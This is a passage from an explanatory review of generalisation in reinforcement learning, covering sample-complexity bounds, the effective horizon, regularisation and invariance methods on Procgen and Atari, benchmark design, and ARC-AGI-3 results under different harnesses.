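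Strong Proximity excludes this case, because no single move is best in both mazes at a point where their trails separate. Strong Proximity also makes a simple algorithm work. At each step, the learner samples $n$ environments and tries every action in each. It uses an oracle to find the best return still possible after each action, then takes the action with the highest average. This algorithm could fail in the trail mazes, because a return of 1 may remain possible in every maze after a move, but by a different route in each. Under Strong Proximity, one policy achieves nearly all of these returns.

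The algorithm needs

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2HA}{\delta}$$

environments per step. For 20 steps, four actions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 320,000 per step, or 6.5 million in all. The number is large, but there are about a trillion possible action sequences. If $\pi^*$ or the oracle is slightly off, the error grows by up to three times the horizon multiplied by each inaccuracy.

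The positive result also requires all environments to share the same deterministic transitions. Malik and colleagues describe it as "several steps removed from the practice of RL", and think the exact condition for efficient generalisation lies between Weak and Strong Proximity. Video game levels with different walls don't meet even the requirement of shared transitions.

### Fewer distinctions between situations

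A learner can also reduce how much it has to learn by treating many situations as the same. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) illustrates this with the children's game "hot and cold". An agent searches an infinite grid for a hidden goal, and after each move it learns only whether it got closer ("warm") or further away ("cold"). It starts within three steps of the goal in training, but much further away in the test.

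An agent that learned a separate move for each position would have no experience of distant ones. But the recent moves and signals are enough to work out a direction, and eight directions suffice to reach the goal in close to the shortest time. Mustakim and Lehnert call such groups of equivalent histories abstract states. With $m$ abstract states, $A$ actions and $T$ training steps, they bound the loss of return in the test by a quantity of order

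$$\frac{1}{m^{A}} + \frac{T}{T+m-1}\,\varepsilon + \frac{m-1}{T+m-1} + B.$$

The term $1/m^A$ is the loss from grouping situations that need different actions, so it shrinks as the number of abstract states, $m$, grows. The next term contains $\varepsilon$, the agent's error about abstract states it visited in training. The fraction $(m-1)/(T+m-1)$ reflects how often the test leads to abstract states that the agent never visited. After $T = 1{,}000$ training steps, it is 0.7% with eight abstract states and 50% with 1,000. $B$ covers any difference between the training and test tasks that remains after grouping, which training cannot remove.

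An intermediate number of abstract states therefore works best. In the grid game, Mustakim and Lehnert varied how many recent moves and signals the agent could use, and found that results were much worse with one or two than with four.

The calculation assumes that the frequencies of abstract states in training and testing are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, which may not be true of real tasks. Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for generalising to more complex tasks, but their upper bound shows only that such a set can improve the guarantee. They leave open how an agent should learn a suitable grouping.

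### Worst cases and ordinary benchmarks

Lower bounds describe the hardest environments that meet their assumptions, and practical tasks may be much easier. Kakade discussed this objection in the lecture that Chaudhry and Ren recorded, after presenting some discouraging bounds. In supervised learning, if the answer is a linear function of $d$ known features, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $d$. An online reinforcement learner can still need on the order of $\min\{2^d, 2^H\}$ samples when the value of each action under the optimal policy is linear in $d$ known features, even if the best action in every state is clearly better than the next best.

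Kakade's evidence that such bounds matter came from an experiment on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. The task was to estimate the value of a fixed policy from recorded data, using features from a neural network trained to evaluate that policy. A standard method gave good estimates with a million samples from the policy itself, but adding recordings of random behaviour made the estimates considerably worse. In a related theorem, errors grow exponentially with the horizon when the data come from a different policy. The experiment supports the concern about reusing data between policies, but it doesn't test how long an agent takes to find a good policy by acting.

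Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested this on 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen levels and small grid worlds. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of them, and DQN in 117. The worst-case bound, of order $HA^H$ steps, poorly predicted how long they took. Its rank correlation with PPO's learning time was 0.24, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and it was typically wrong by a factor of about 70 billion. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the bound is about $10^{25}$ steps, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

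One reason is that random play is often informative. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would give the highest return if it then played at random. Random play almost never finds the reward in the tree with a single reward, but in many games it earns more after a good move than after a bad one.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a measure called the effective horizon. Suppose an agent tries every sequence of $k$ actions and judges each by $m$ episodes of random play afterwards. If $m$ is just large enough for the agent to find an optimal policy, the effective horizon is $h = k + \log_A m$, with $k$ chosen to minimise $h$, and the number of steps needed is $H^2A^h$. For *Freeway*, $h$ is at most 10.2, so the bound is about 180 million steps. This is over a hundred times too high, but far closer than $10^{25}$. Across the benchmark,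 the bound's rank correlation with PPO's learning time was 0.81.

A policy that already has some skill can also replace the random play, which helps explain why pre-trained agents often learn faster. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows a related limit for language models. If the pre-trained model gives too little probability to good responses, every algorithm in the framework the paper studies takes a long time to run, even if it needs little data.

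The effective horizon doesn't capture generalisation between states. Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments without randomness partly to avoid this issue, since an agent can solve them by learning a fixed sequence of actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, a follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), covers environments with randomness. The paper separates random exploration from learning, so that a neural network only has to generalise to data like its training data. The resulting bounds on the data needed are exponential in the effective horizon and also depend on the complexity of the functions the agent can learn.

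The exponential bounds concern how much data it takes to find out how well policies do, which is a separate question from how many training levels are needed to generalise to new ones. If the learner knew every policy's return on each training level, the supervised formula would give that number, with levels in place of examples. For a million policies and returns between 0 and 1, about 3,500 randomly drawn levels would keep every generalisation gap below 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the horizon. With Procgen's usual 200 levels, the bound on the gap would be 0.21.

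Real policy networks belong to far larger families. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the same formula gives a figure of over four billion levels, so it can't explain why agents sometimes generalise from a few hundred. It also gives no reason to choose between two policies that both earn the full return on every training level. The epistemic POMDP argument applies to that choice.

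## What regularisation, data augmentation and invariance can and cannot do

Two policies can both earn the full return on every training level and still perform differently on new ones. Supervised learning has the same problem, since many predictors can fit a training set perfectly but not all of them generalise equally well. Its practitioners mostly address this with regularisation, meaning changes to training that discourage a network from relying on peculiarities of its training data. Two groups tested such methods on reinforcement learning agents in 2018.

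### Borrowed tools in CoinRun and Atari games

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen. The agent starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right. They trained PPO agents on different numbers of levels, using two network designs. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

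| Training levels | Shallow network, training | Shallow network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

As in supervised learning, the gap closes as the number of examples grows. The deeper network made no difference with 100 levels but added ten points with 500.

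Cobbe and colleagues tried standard regularisation methods on the deeper network with 500 levels. A penalty on large weights clearly reduced the gap between training and test scores. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced it less. Data augmentation, here covering random rectangles of the picture with random colours, raised test scores. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics of each batch, also raised them. Combining the weight penalty, augmentation and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, so they may all address much the same cause.

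Making the agent act more randomly during training, which has no equivalent for a classifier, helped more than any of these methods. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones worked about as well as raising the entropy bonus.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) gives a reason for caution about combining such methods. When an agent on CoinRun is already trained with a weight penalty and data augmentation, the noise from dropout or batch normalisation may destabilise training while adding little regularisation.

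CoinRun suits these tools because one rule, to run right and jump over obstacles, works in every level. (The same feature makes it a case of goal misgeneralisation, since the test can't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs right.)

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) set a harder test. They trained DQN agents on the standard version of an Atari game and tested them on variants that the game's designers had built in. The table shows five of the nine variants.

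| Variant | No regularisation | Dropout and weight penalty | Trained on the variant itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and denser traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |

Regularisation raised the average score on seven of the nine variants, often by less than the variation between runs. The most striking improvement, on Freeway with faster traffic, was still modest in absolute terms, because an agent that always repeats the single best action scores 5.0 there. Farebrother and colleagues concluded that regularisation alone was not enough. It helped more when the agents could continue training in the variant. After another 50 million frames on Hero, the regularised agent scored 4,105 points and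 the unregularised one 497, but this is no longer zero-shot generalisation because the agents had trained on the variant.

These agents had trained on a single version of each game, so nothing in their experience indicated that traffic could speed up. A weight penalty favours simpler functions, but it contains no information about which features of the game will change.

### What a policy can safely ignore

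Sometimes a designer does know what will change. A policy is invariant to a feature if changing that feature alone never changes its actions. Xie and Zhang, in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the state as $s = \phi_m(u)$, where $u$ is the underlying situation, such as the positions of the player and the obstacles, and $\phi_m$ is the way level $m$ draws it. An invariant policy satisfies

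$$\pi(\cdot \mid \phi_m(u)) = \pi(\cdot \mid \phi_{m'}(u))$$

for every situation $u$ and every pair of levels $m$ and $m'$. If new levels differ from the training levels only in colours and backgrounds, such a policy does as well on them as it did in training.

Xie and Zhang's method improved on PPO in Procgen, but its formal guarantee for new levels is weak. It bounds the loss in return by $\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}(1-M)$, where $M$ is the probability that a randomly drawn level is one of the training levels. Procgen has a nearly unlimited supply of levels, so $M$ is close to zero and the bound is nearly as large as the largest possible loss.

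Data augmentation teaches an agent invariance by training it on altered images. This works only if the alteration doesn't change the right action. Recolouring a maze leaves the route unchanged, but mirroring it swaps left and right.

Maze levels differ most in their layout, which the agent can't ignore because it determines the route. When Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal, the agent saw only its own position, so each image contained hardly any information about the level. But the agent had a memory and learned to recognise each training maze from the first moves it made there.

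The agent solved about 85% of its 128 training mazes, but on new mazes it never did better than the random policy it had started with. In principle, seven yes-or-no tests can be enough to identify one maze among 128, since $2^7 = 128$. Once the agent has recognised a maze, following a known route is much quicker than searching, so training rewards recognition over a general search.

The experimenters had removed the layout from the image, but the agent recovered it by bumping into walls. An invariant observation therefore doesn't guarantee an invariant policy. The result also qualifies the case for giving agents memory. The best policy in an epistemic POMDP generally needs memory, but this agent used it to identify training levels.

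An agent trained on far more mazes can learn to use its memory in ways that also work in new mazes. In RandomMazes, another of Cobbe and colleagues' games, the agent has a memory and sees only a 9-by-9 patch around itself. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap fell below one percentage point at 64,000 training mazes, whereas in CoinRun 8,000 training levels were enough to make it that small.

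### Why learning values encourages level recognition

The hidden-wall agent had to act to find out which level it was in. When the picture is visible, a common design can lead the network to identify the level from the background. PPO trains a policy, called the actor, together with an estimate of future return, called the critic. In agents that learn from pictures, the two usually share one network.

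*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes two levels of the Procgen game Ninja that begin with the same scene in different colours. The agent should move right in both, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. The reward of 10 comes only at the end. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the opening scene is worth 7.86 in the short level and 6.05 in the long one.

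The right action is the same in both levels, but the values differ, and only the background in the opening scene indicates which value is correct. To predict values accurately, the network must learn to associate a black background with a short level and a blue background with a long one. Because the policy uses the same internal features, it can come to depend on the background too.

An image classifier doesn't face this conflict between learning a policy and estimating values, because it learns only one kind of output. Raileanu and Fergus looked for signs of the conflict by training PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels had larger errors in their value estimates but did better on new levels. This is consistent with the conflict, but training on more levels could also cause both effects separately.

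Raileanu and Fergus's remedy, DAAC, uses separate networks for the policy and the value function. According to them, earlier attempts that only separated the two failed because the policy's own training signal is too sparse and noisy to produce good features. DAAC therefore also trains the policy network to predict the advantage of each action, which depends less on the length of the level than the value does.

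IDAAC, the full method, adds a second program that looks at the policy network's features for two moments of an episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first came earlier. The policy network trains to minimise

$$-\tfrac12\log D - \tfrac12\log(1-D),$$

which is smallest at $D = \tfrac12$, when the features give no clue to the order. They then carry little information about how many steps remain.

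With PPO's average Procgen score set to 100, DAAC reached 162 on new levels and IDAAC 164. PPG, which separates the two tasks in a different way, did better than IDAAC on the training levels (145 against 132) but worse on new ones (152). IDAAC differs from DAAC in hiding the order of events, but this raised the score by less than the variation between runs, so nearly all the improvement over PPO came from the separate networks and the advantage prediction.

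*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared what the actor and critic learn when they are separate networks and when they share one. A separate actor's features contained 20% less information than the shared network's about which training level the agent was in, and a separate critic's contained 35% more. The separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so their advantage didn't come from size.

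For example, an inspector on an assembly line only needs to know whether a part is defective to accept or reject it. But to predict the total reward to come, the inspector needs to know how many parts are left, which differs between levels and doesn't help in judging the current part.

Later results also correct the earlier account. Garcin and colleagues found that separating the actor and critic was enough to improve PPO, and that adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. Information about values also doesn't always harm the actor. PPG trains the actor's features to predict values, but it uses large and varied batches, which seem to favour features that hold across levels.

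Even when the actor and critic are separate networks, they aren't independent, because the advantages that train the actor are computed from the critic's estimates. Some changes to the critic's training improved its predictions but led the agent to collect worse data, and the policy performed worse.

### Targets that move during training

In supervised learning, a photograph's label stays the same throughout training. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) lists three things that change for a reinforcement learning agent even if its environment doesn't. The agent reaches new states as its policy improves. The true value of each state changes because it depends on the policy. The targets used to train the agent's value estimates also change, because they contain other estimates that are changing.

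One experiment tested whether a temporary change in the training data does lasting harm. It used CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, because the data could be controlled. The classifiers made 2,500 passes through the training set. For the first 1,000, the data had a fault that gradually faded out. The remaining 1,500 used the complete, correct data.

| Fault in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
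|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random wrong labels, redrawn every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few pictures at first, then more | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The growing set of pictures did the most damage, even though all its labels were correct. It also most closely resembles the situation of an agent that gradually discovers its environment.

Igl and colleagues think that a network keeps its early features if they are good enough, instead of learning better ones. In a further test, they varied how useful the early features were for the final task. Features that allowed about 30% accuracy did little harm, because the network replaced them. Features that allowed about 60% markedly lowered the final test accuracy. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, the agent did worse because it forgot something useful it had learned early.

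The faulty history affected the features but not the answers on the training pictures. When a new network learned only to reproduce those answers, it did as well on test pictures as a classifier that had never seen faulty data. Igl and colleagues used this result to design ITER, a method for agents that periodically trains a new network to copy the agent, then continues training with the copy. ITER raised average test scores on six Procgen games with 500 training levels, even for agents that already had a weight penalty. In Climber, it raised the test score without raising the training score.

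The evidence that moving targets harm agents is less direct than the evidence that they harm classifiers. Igl and colleagues note that copying a network into a new one can improve test results even when the data never changed, so ITER's success doesn't show that moving targets caused the harm. They also left out Maze and Heist, among other games, because earlier PPO agents had hardly improved on new levels of those games during training.

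### Averaging many copies of a finished policy

Distillation trains new networks to copy an agent that has finished training, so their targets are fixed. Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) averaged the outputs of several such copies. Networks with different random starting weights tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere, so averaging cancels some of their individual errors.

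For $N$ copies, they prove that with high probability the shortfall from the best possible test return is at most

$$K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the environment, the networks and the data. The number $\kappa$ measures how far a test situation can be from the nearest training situation. The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- Every situation that an optimal agent meets in the test is a transformed version of a training situation, for example a rotated one, and the best action is the same in both.
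- The training data contain every transformation in a smaller, complete set, such as all quarter turns.
- The copied policy is optimal on the training levels.
- The networks are infinitely wide, and the environment and policies respond smoothly to small changes.

The simulated arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle has this symmetry. For two, four and eight evenly spaced training positions, $\kappa$ is 1.41, 0.77 and 0.39. With four positions, averaging ten copies raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging a hundred raised it to 0.98. Adding copies shrinks only the second term of the bound. A single copy trained on eight positions did better than a hundred averaged copies trained on four.

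In Four Rooms, which has no obvious symmetry of this kind, an ensemble of ten copies also did better than a single copy on each of three datasets. The best ensemble was trained on the original agent's behaviour from many different starting points. It clearly outperformed the original agent on new layouts, and collecting its data took only about 12% more steps than the original training. But averaging discards the disagreement between networks, which LEEP and ExpGen use as a sign that the agent should try something else.

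### Which differences between levels these methods can handle

Methods borrowed from supervised learning are most reliable when levels differ only in appearance. Raileanu and Fergus tested IDAAC on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with a randomly chosen video playing in the background. It did much better than PPO and the data-augmentation method UCB-DrAC. When layouts differ but the same rule about nearby objects works in every level, as in CoinRun, regularisation and a few thousand training levels can bring an agent's performance on new levels close to its training performance.

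Games that require a route through the whole level are different. The table gives Zisselman and colleagues' average scores on 200 training levels, then on new levels.

| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 / 2.9 | 12.8 / 9.2 | 21.8 / 18.5 |
| Plunder | 9.4 / 7.8 | 10.2 / 8.3 | 24.6 / 23.3 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.6 | 8.5 / 6.3 | 6.4 / 5.6 |
| Heist | 6.1 / 2.4 | 6.2 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 3.5 |

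On Maze, IDAAC cut the generalisation gap from 3.5 points to 0.8 entirely by doing worse on the training mazes. It solved no more new mazes than PPO. An agent that can't recognise a level can't use a memorised route, but that doesn't teach it to find a new one. On Heist, both methods only brought the test score up to Procgen's level for trivial performance.

Zisselman and colleagues attribute IDAAC's success on BigFish and Plunder to invariance to colour. That can't be the full explanation for Plunder, where PPO's training and test scores were already close and IDAAC improved both by about the same amount. Much of IDAAC's benefit there must come from learning the game better.

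Regularisation helps only partially and unpredictably when a game's rules or speeds change in ways the agent never encountered in training, as in the Atari variants. More varied training, or further training in the new version, gives the agent the information it lacks.

All these methods are meant to make the agent's first choice right more often, but none of them trains it to respond when that choice fails. In the guessing game, an agent that misjudges 10% of new images and keeps repeating each wrong guess makes two wrong guesses per image on average. Halving its error rate through better regularisation would reduce this to one. Keeping the 10% error rate but trying the other labels in random order after a failure would reduce it to 0.5.

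## How generalisation is measured

Which of these two agents generalises better depends on the test. The one that misjudges fewer images does better when only one guess per image is allowed, and the one that tries other labels after a failure does better when 20 are allowed. The test's designer therefore has to decide which levels the agent faces, how long it may keep trying, and what it may see and remember.

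### Choosing the levels and the rules

Kirk and colleagues treat zero-shot generalisation as a class of problems. A researcher defines a problem in this class by choosing a family of environments, the training contexts, the test contexts, and a budget of steps or episodes. In some versions, the learner may also choose which training contexts to practise on next. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method can improve generalisation across the whole class, since a change that helps in some settings may harm performance in others.

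Test contexts can lie inside or outside the range of the training contexts. Suppose a simulated robot trains with gravity between 8 and 12 m/s² and carries loads of 1 to 5 kg. A test with gravity of 10 m/s² and a load of 3 kg requires interpolation, and a test with gravity of 15 m/s² requires extrapolation. In an intermediate case, the test combines values that each appeared in training but never together, such as a heavy load under strong gravity when the robot carried heavy loads only under weak gravity during training.

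Kirk and colleagues borrow categories from research on language to describe differences between tasks that are hard to express as numbers. An agent that can stack blocks might have to build a new arrangement, use more blocks than it did in training, or handle blocks of a new colour. It could handle the new colour easily and still fail when given more blocks.

The researcher also decides whether the agent sees the context. This choice, along with whether the agent has memory, can make the same environment a much easier or harder test. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that sees the context can always earn 1. If both contexts are equally common, an agent that doesn't see the context earns 0.5 on average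 on its first try, whichever action it takes. If it remembers its first reward, it can earn 1 on every later try in the same context.

Kirk and colleagues give a practical reason for ruling out further training on the test levels. Where mistakes are serious, experts may have to verify or audit a policy before anyone uses it, and they would have to repeat this expensive work after every update. Even without updates, a policy with memory changes its behaviour during an episode, so an audit would have to cover how it acts after many different histories.

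### Why a small gap is not enough

The near-zero gap of a random policy follows from the way the levels are drawn. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$, and draw $n$ training levels from the same distribution as the test levels. If nobody used those levels to choose $\pi$, then on average over possible draws

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{c_i}(\pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_c\big[J_c(\pi)\big] = 0.$$

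The equation holds for any policy fixed in advance, including one that never moves, but it fails for a trained policy because training selects the policy for its return on those same levels.

In a single experiment, a random policy's generalisation gap will differ slightly from zero by chance. If the policy solves 10% of all levels, its success rate on 200 random training levels will have a standard deviation of at most 2.1 percentage points. The policy would still have one of the smallest gaps on any leaderboard, even though it fails 90% of levels.

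Two agents can also differ greatly in skill and have the same generalisation gap, as EDE and PPO do on BigFish. If the test levels are easier than the training levels, even an agent that has memorised a lot may show no gap.

Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the generalisation gap, because benchmark games differ so much from the tasks people eventually care about. Suppose algorithm A has a higher test return than algorithm B but also a much larger gap. Someone who plans to use one of them on another task might prefer B, since its training performance is a better guide to how it will perform later. That preference is reasonable only if a small gap on the benchmark predicts a small gap on the real task, which would need separate evidence. Kirk and colleagues still treat test return as the main measure, and recommend measuring it on benchmarks for specific difficulties such as visual distraction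 or rare rewards.

### What the number of training levels changes

The size of the training set affects both scores. When Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, they trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, in the hard setting. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between the two scores.

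Cobbe and colleagues found that in many games the training score also rose as they added levels beyond a certain number. In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. They attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which what the agent learns on some levels helps it solve others. Generalisation can therefore raise both the training score and the test score, so the gap between them would miss part of the benefit.

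Comparing methods at only 200 training levels can mislead. In CoinRun, a researcher who tested only at 100 training levels would have concluded that the deeper network was no better than the shallow one. Comparing methods at several training-set sizes also indicates how many fewer levels one method needs than another, which is useful when levels take a lot of work to make.

### The limits of random level generators

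A generator gives researchers as many new levels as they want, all from one distribution, as the i.i.d. assumption requires. But Procgen identifies each level only by a seed, the number from which it generates the level. Levels 200 and 201 are no more alike than levels 200 and 5,000. Researchers can't use seeds to select mazes with longer corridors than those in training, or the same maze in different colours.

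Kirk and colleagues argue that relying entirely on procedural generation limits how precise research can be. They recommend combining it with factors that the experimenter controls. The Distracting Control Suite, for example, uses a list of numbers to set the colours of objects and the angle of the camera in simulated control tasks.

Such controls would help with questions that Procgen leaves open. For example, researchers could change only the colours of familiar levels to check whether insensitivity to colour explains IDAAC's success on BigFish. Without such a test, they have to infer the reason from scores on games that differ in many ways.

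*Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that makes controlled changes to the context. It divides the context into a behavioural part, which covers rules such as what each action does and what earns a reward, and a physical part, which covers layout, shape and location. So far, Mesbah and Wu have varied only the physical part, which should be the easiest case for an agent that has already learned the rules.

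They trained two kinds of world model, a learned model that predicts what follows each action, in one room of a four-room grid. They then measured its prediction error $E_c$ in each of the other rooms, without further training, and reported

$$G_c = \log_{10}\frac{E_c}{E_{\text{train}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the model predicts as well in the new room as in the training room, and a value of 1 means its error is ten times as large in the new room.

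The result depended strongly on how the agent perceived the grid. When it observed its position and direction, the error grew in new rooms, especially at positions far outside the training range. The error stayed much more stable when the agent observed its distance from nearby obstacles, and fell in between when it had both kinds of information.

Whether a test level requires interpolation or extrapolation therefore depends on what the agent perceives as well as on the level. A room further along the grid is outside the training range for an agent that perceives coordinates, but may be within it for one that perceives distances to walls. Mesbah and Wu call the distance version an optimistic reference because it is designed to be insensitive to changes of location. They also ran tests that changed only the location or only the layout. The location test is easier to interpret, because in the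 layout test a model given only its position cannot detect that a wall has moved.

Mesbah and Wu measured predictions rather than return, so their experiment doesn't show how well an agent would act in the new rooms. A planner can work well despite large errors about places it never needs to visit, but one small error about a doorway could ruin its route. Mesbah and Wu leave changes in the rules to later work.

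### One policy that is best everywhere

Controlled changes can create a different problem if they change the right action and the agent can't tell. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes, as an informal rule for benchmark designers, that a single policy should be optimal in every training and test environment.

Supervised learning usually meets this condition because a photograph of a dog has the same label wherever it appears. Changing the textures in CoinRun also leaves the best action unchanged. But if a designer changes the gravity or friction in a robot simulator and the agent observes only the positions and speeds of its joints, the agent can't detect the change from a single observation, even though the best action may be different.

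For example, a robot has to make ten jumps of the same length. The right push is 2 under weak gravity and 6 under strong gravity, and the two gravities are equally common. The penalty for each jump is the squared difference between the robot's push and the right one.

| What the robot knows | What it does | Cost of ten jumps |
|---|---|---|
| The gravity | Pushes with 2 or 6, as required | 0 |
| Nothing, but it remembers its first jump | Pushes with 4, then corrects itself | 4 |
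| Nothing, and it has no memory | Always pushes with 4 | 40 |

The policy that does best on average for the robot without a memory is wrong in both worlds. Irpan and Song point out that with only a few training worlds, a learner may fit the best actions for some of them, but as the number of worlds grows, it moves towards a compromise. A poor test score is then weak evidence of how well the learner generalises, since no policy of the permitted kind could have done well.

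They suggest two fixes. The designer can show the agent the strength of gravity, or let the policy work it out from the history of the episode. They cite an earlier experiment in which a policy with a memory learned to encode the hidden physical settings in its internal state.

Memory doesn't fully restore the principle, as the table shows. The robot that learns from its first jump still loses 4, while one that knew the gravity would lose nothing. Whenever a policy must lose reward to learn which environment it is in, it can't match the best informed policy in every environment. Designers who applied the principle strictly would have to exclude most tests of exploration.

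Satisfying the principle also doesn't make a test easy. The mazes in Procgen satisfy it, because the agent sees the whole maze and one policy could find the shortest route from any image. Agents trained on 200 levels still fail on new levels. Irpan and Song acknowledge that a policy can maximise return on the training environments without being the best policy everywhere.

The designer of a test that deliberately hides the rules needs another standard of comparison, such as the performance of people attempting the same task for the first time.

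### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation took this approach in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In contextual MDP terms, each game is a new context, and all its levels share the same rules. An agent that works out the rules on the first level and remembers them can use them on the rest.

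The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible. They also checked that the games were different enough. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

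$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A cap on the score limits how much an agent gains by finding an unintended shortcut. In a game with five levels, the first level has weight 1 and the fifth has weight 5, and the score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finishes. The total score is the average over all games.

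These rules make the score hard to interpret at a glance. Each row of the table describes an agent that plays every five-level game in the same way.

| Levels finished | Actions compared with the human baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 3.65 times as many | 0.5% |
| First two | 1.6 times as many | 7.8% |
| All five | Twice as many | 25% |
| First four | The same | 66.7% |

An agent that finishes every game, but slowly, can score far lower than one that finishes none, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that the agent solved a quarter of the games.

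The human baseline comes from ten members of the public per game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took and uses the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of finishers is even. It leaves out people who didn't finish, so the baseline describes fairly successful players. When the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that an average person would finish them all.

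Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, though this costs money. To limit the expense, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished at that pace earns only 4%. But the levels come in order, so an agent that learns slowly at first loses the chance to show on later levels what it has learned.

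### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The first scores, on the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, were very low: 0.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20. These language models receive each picture of the game as data and reply with a move.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. The company looked for the reason in the harness, the software that gives a model information, stores what it should remember and carries out its actions.

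The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness kept the model's replies but discarded its reasoning after every action. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score tripled when the company kept the reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

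ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard set-up without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. It later began to report results with two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations.

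The next large jump came in September with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with different amounts of reasoning, and the cost of each test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
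| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

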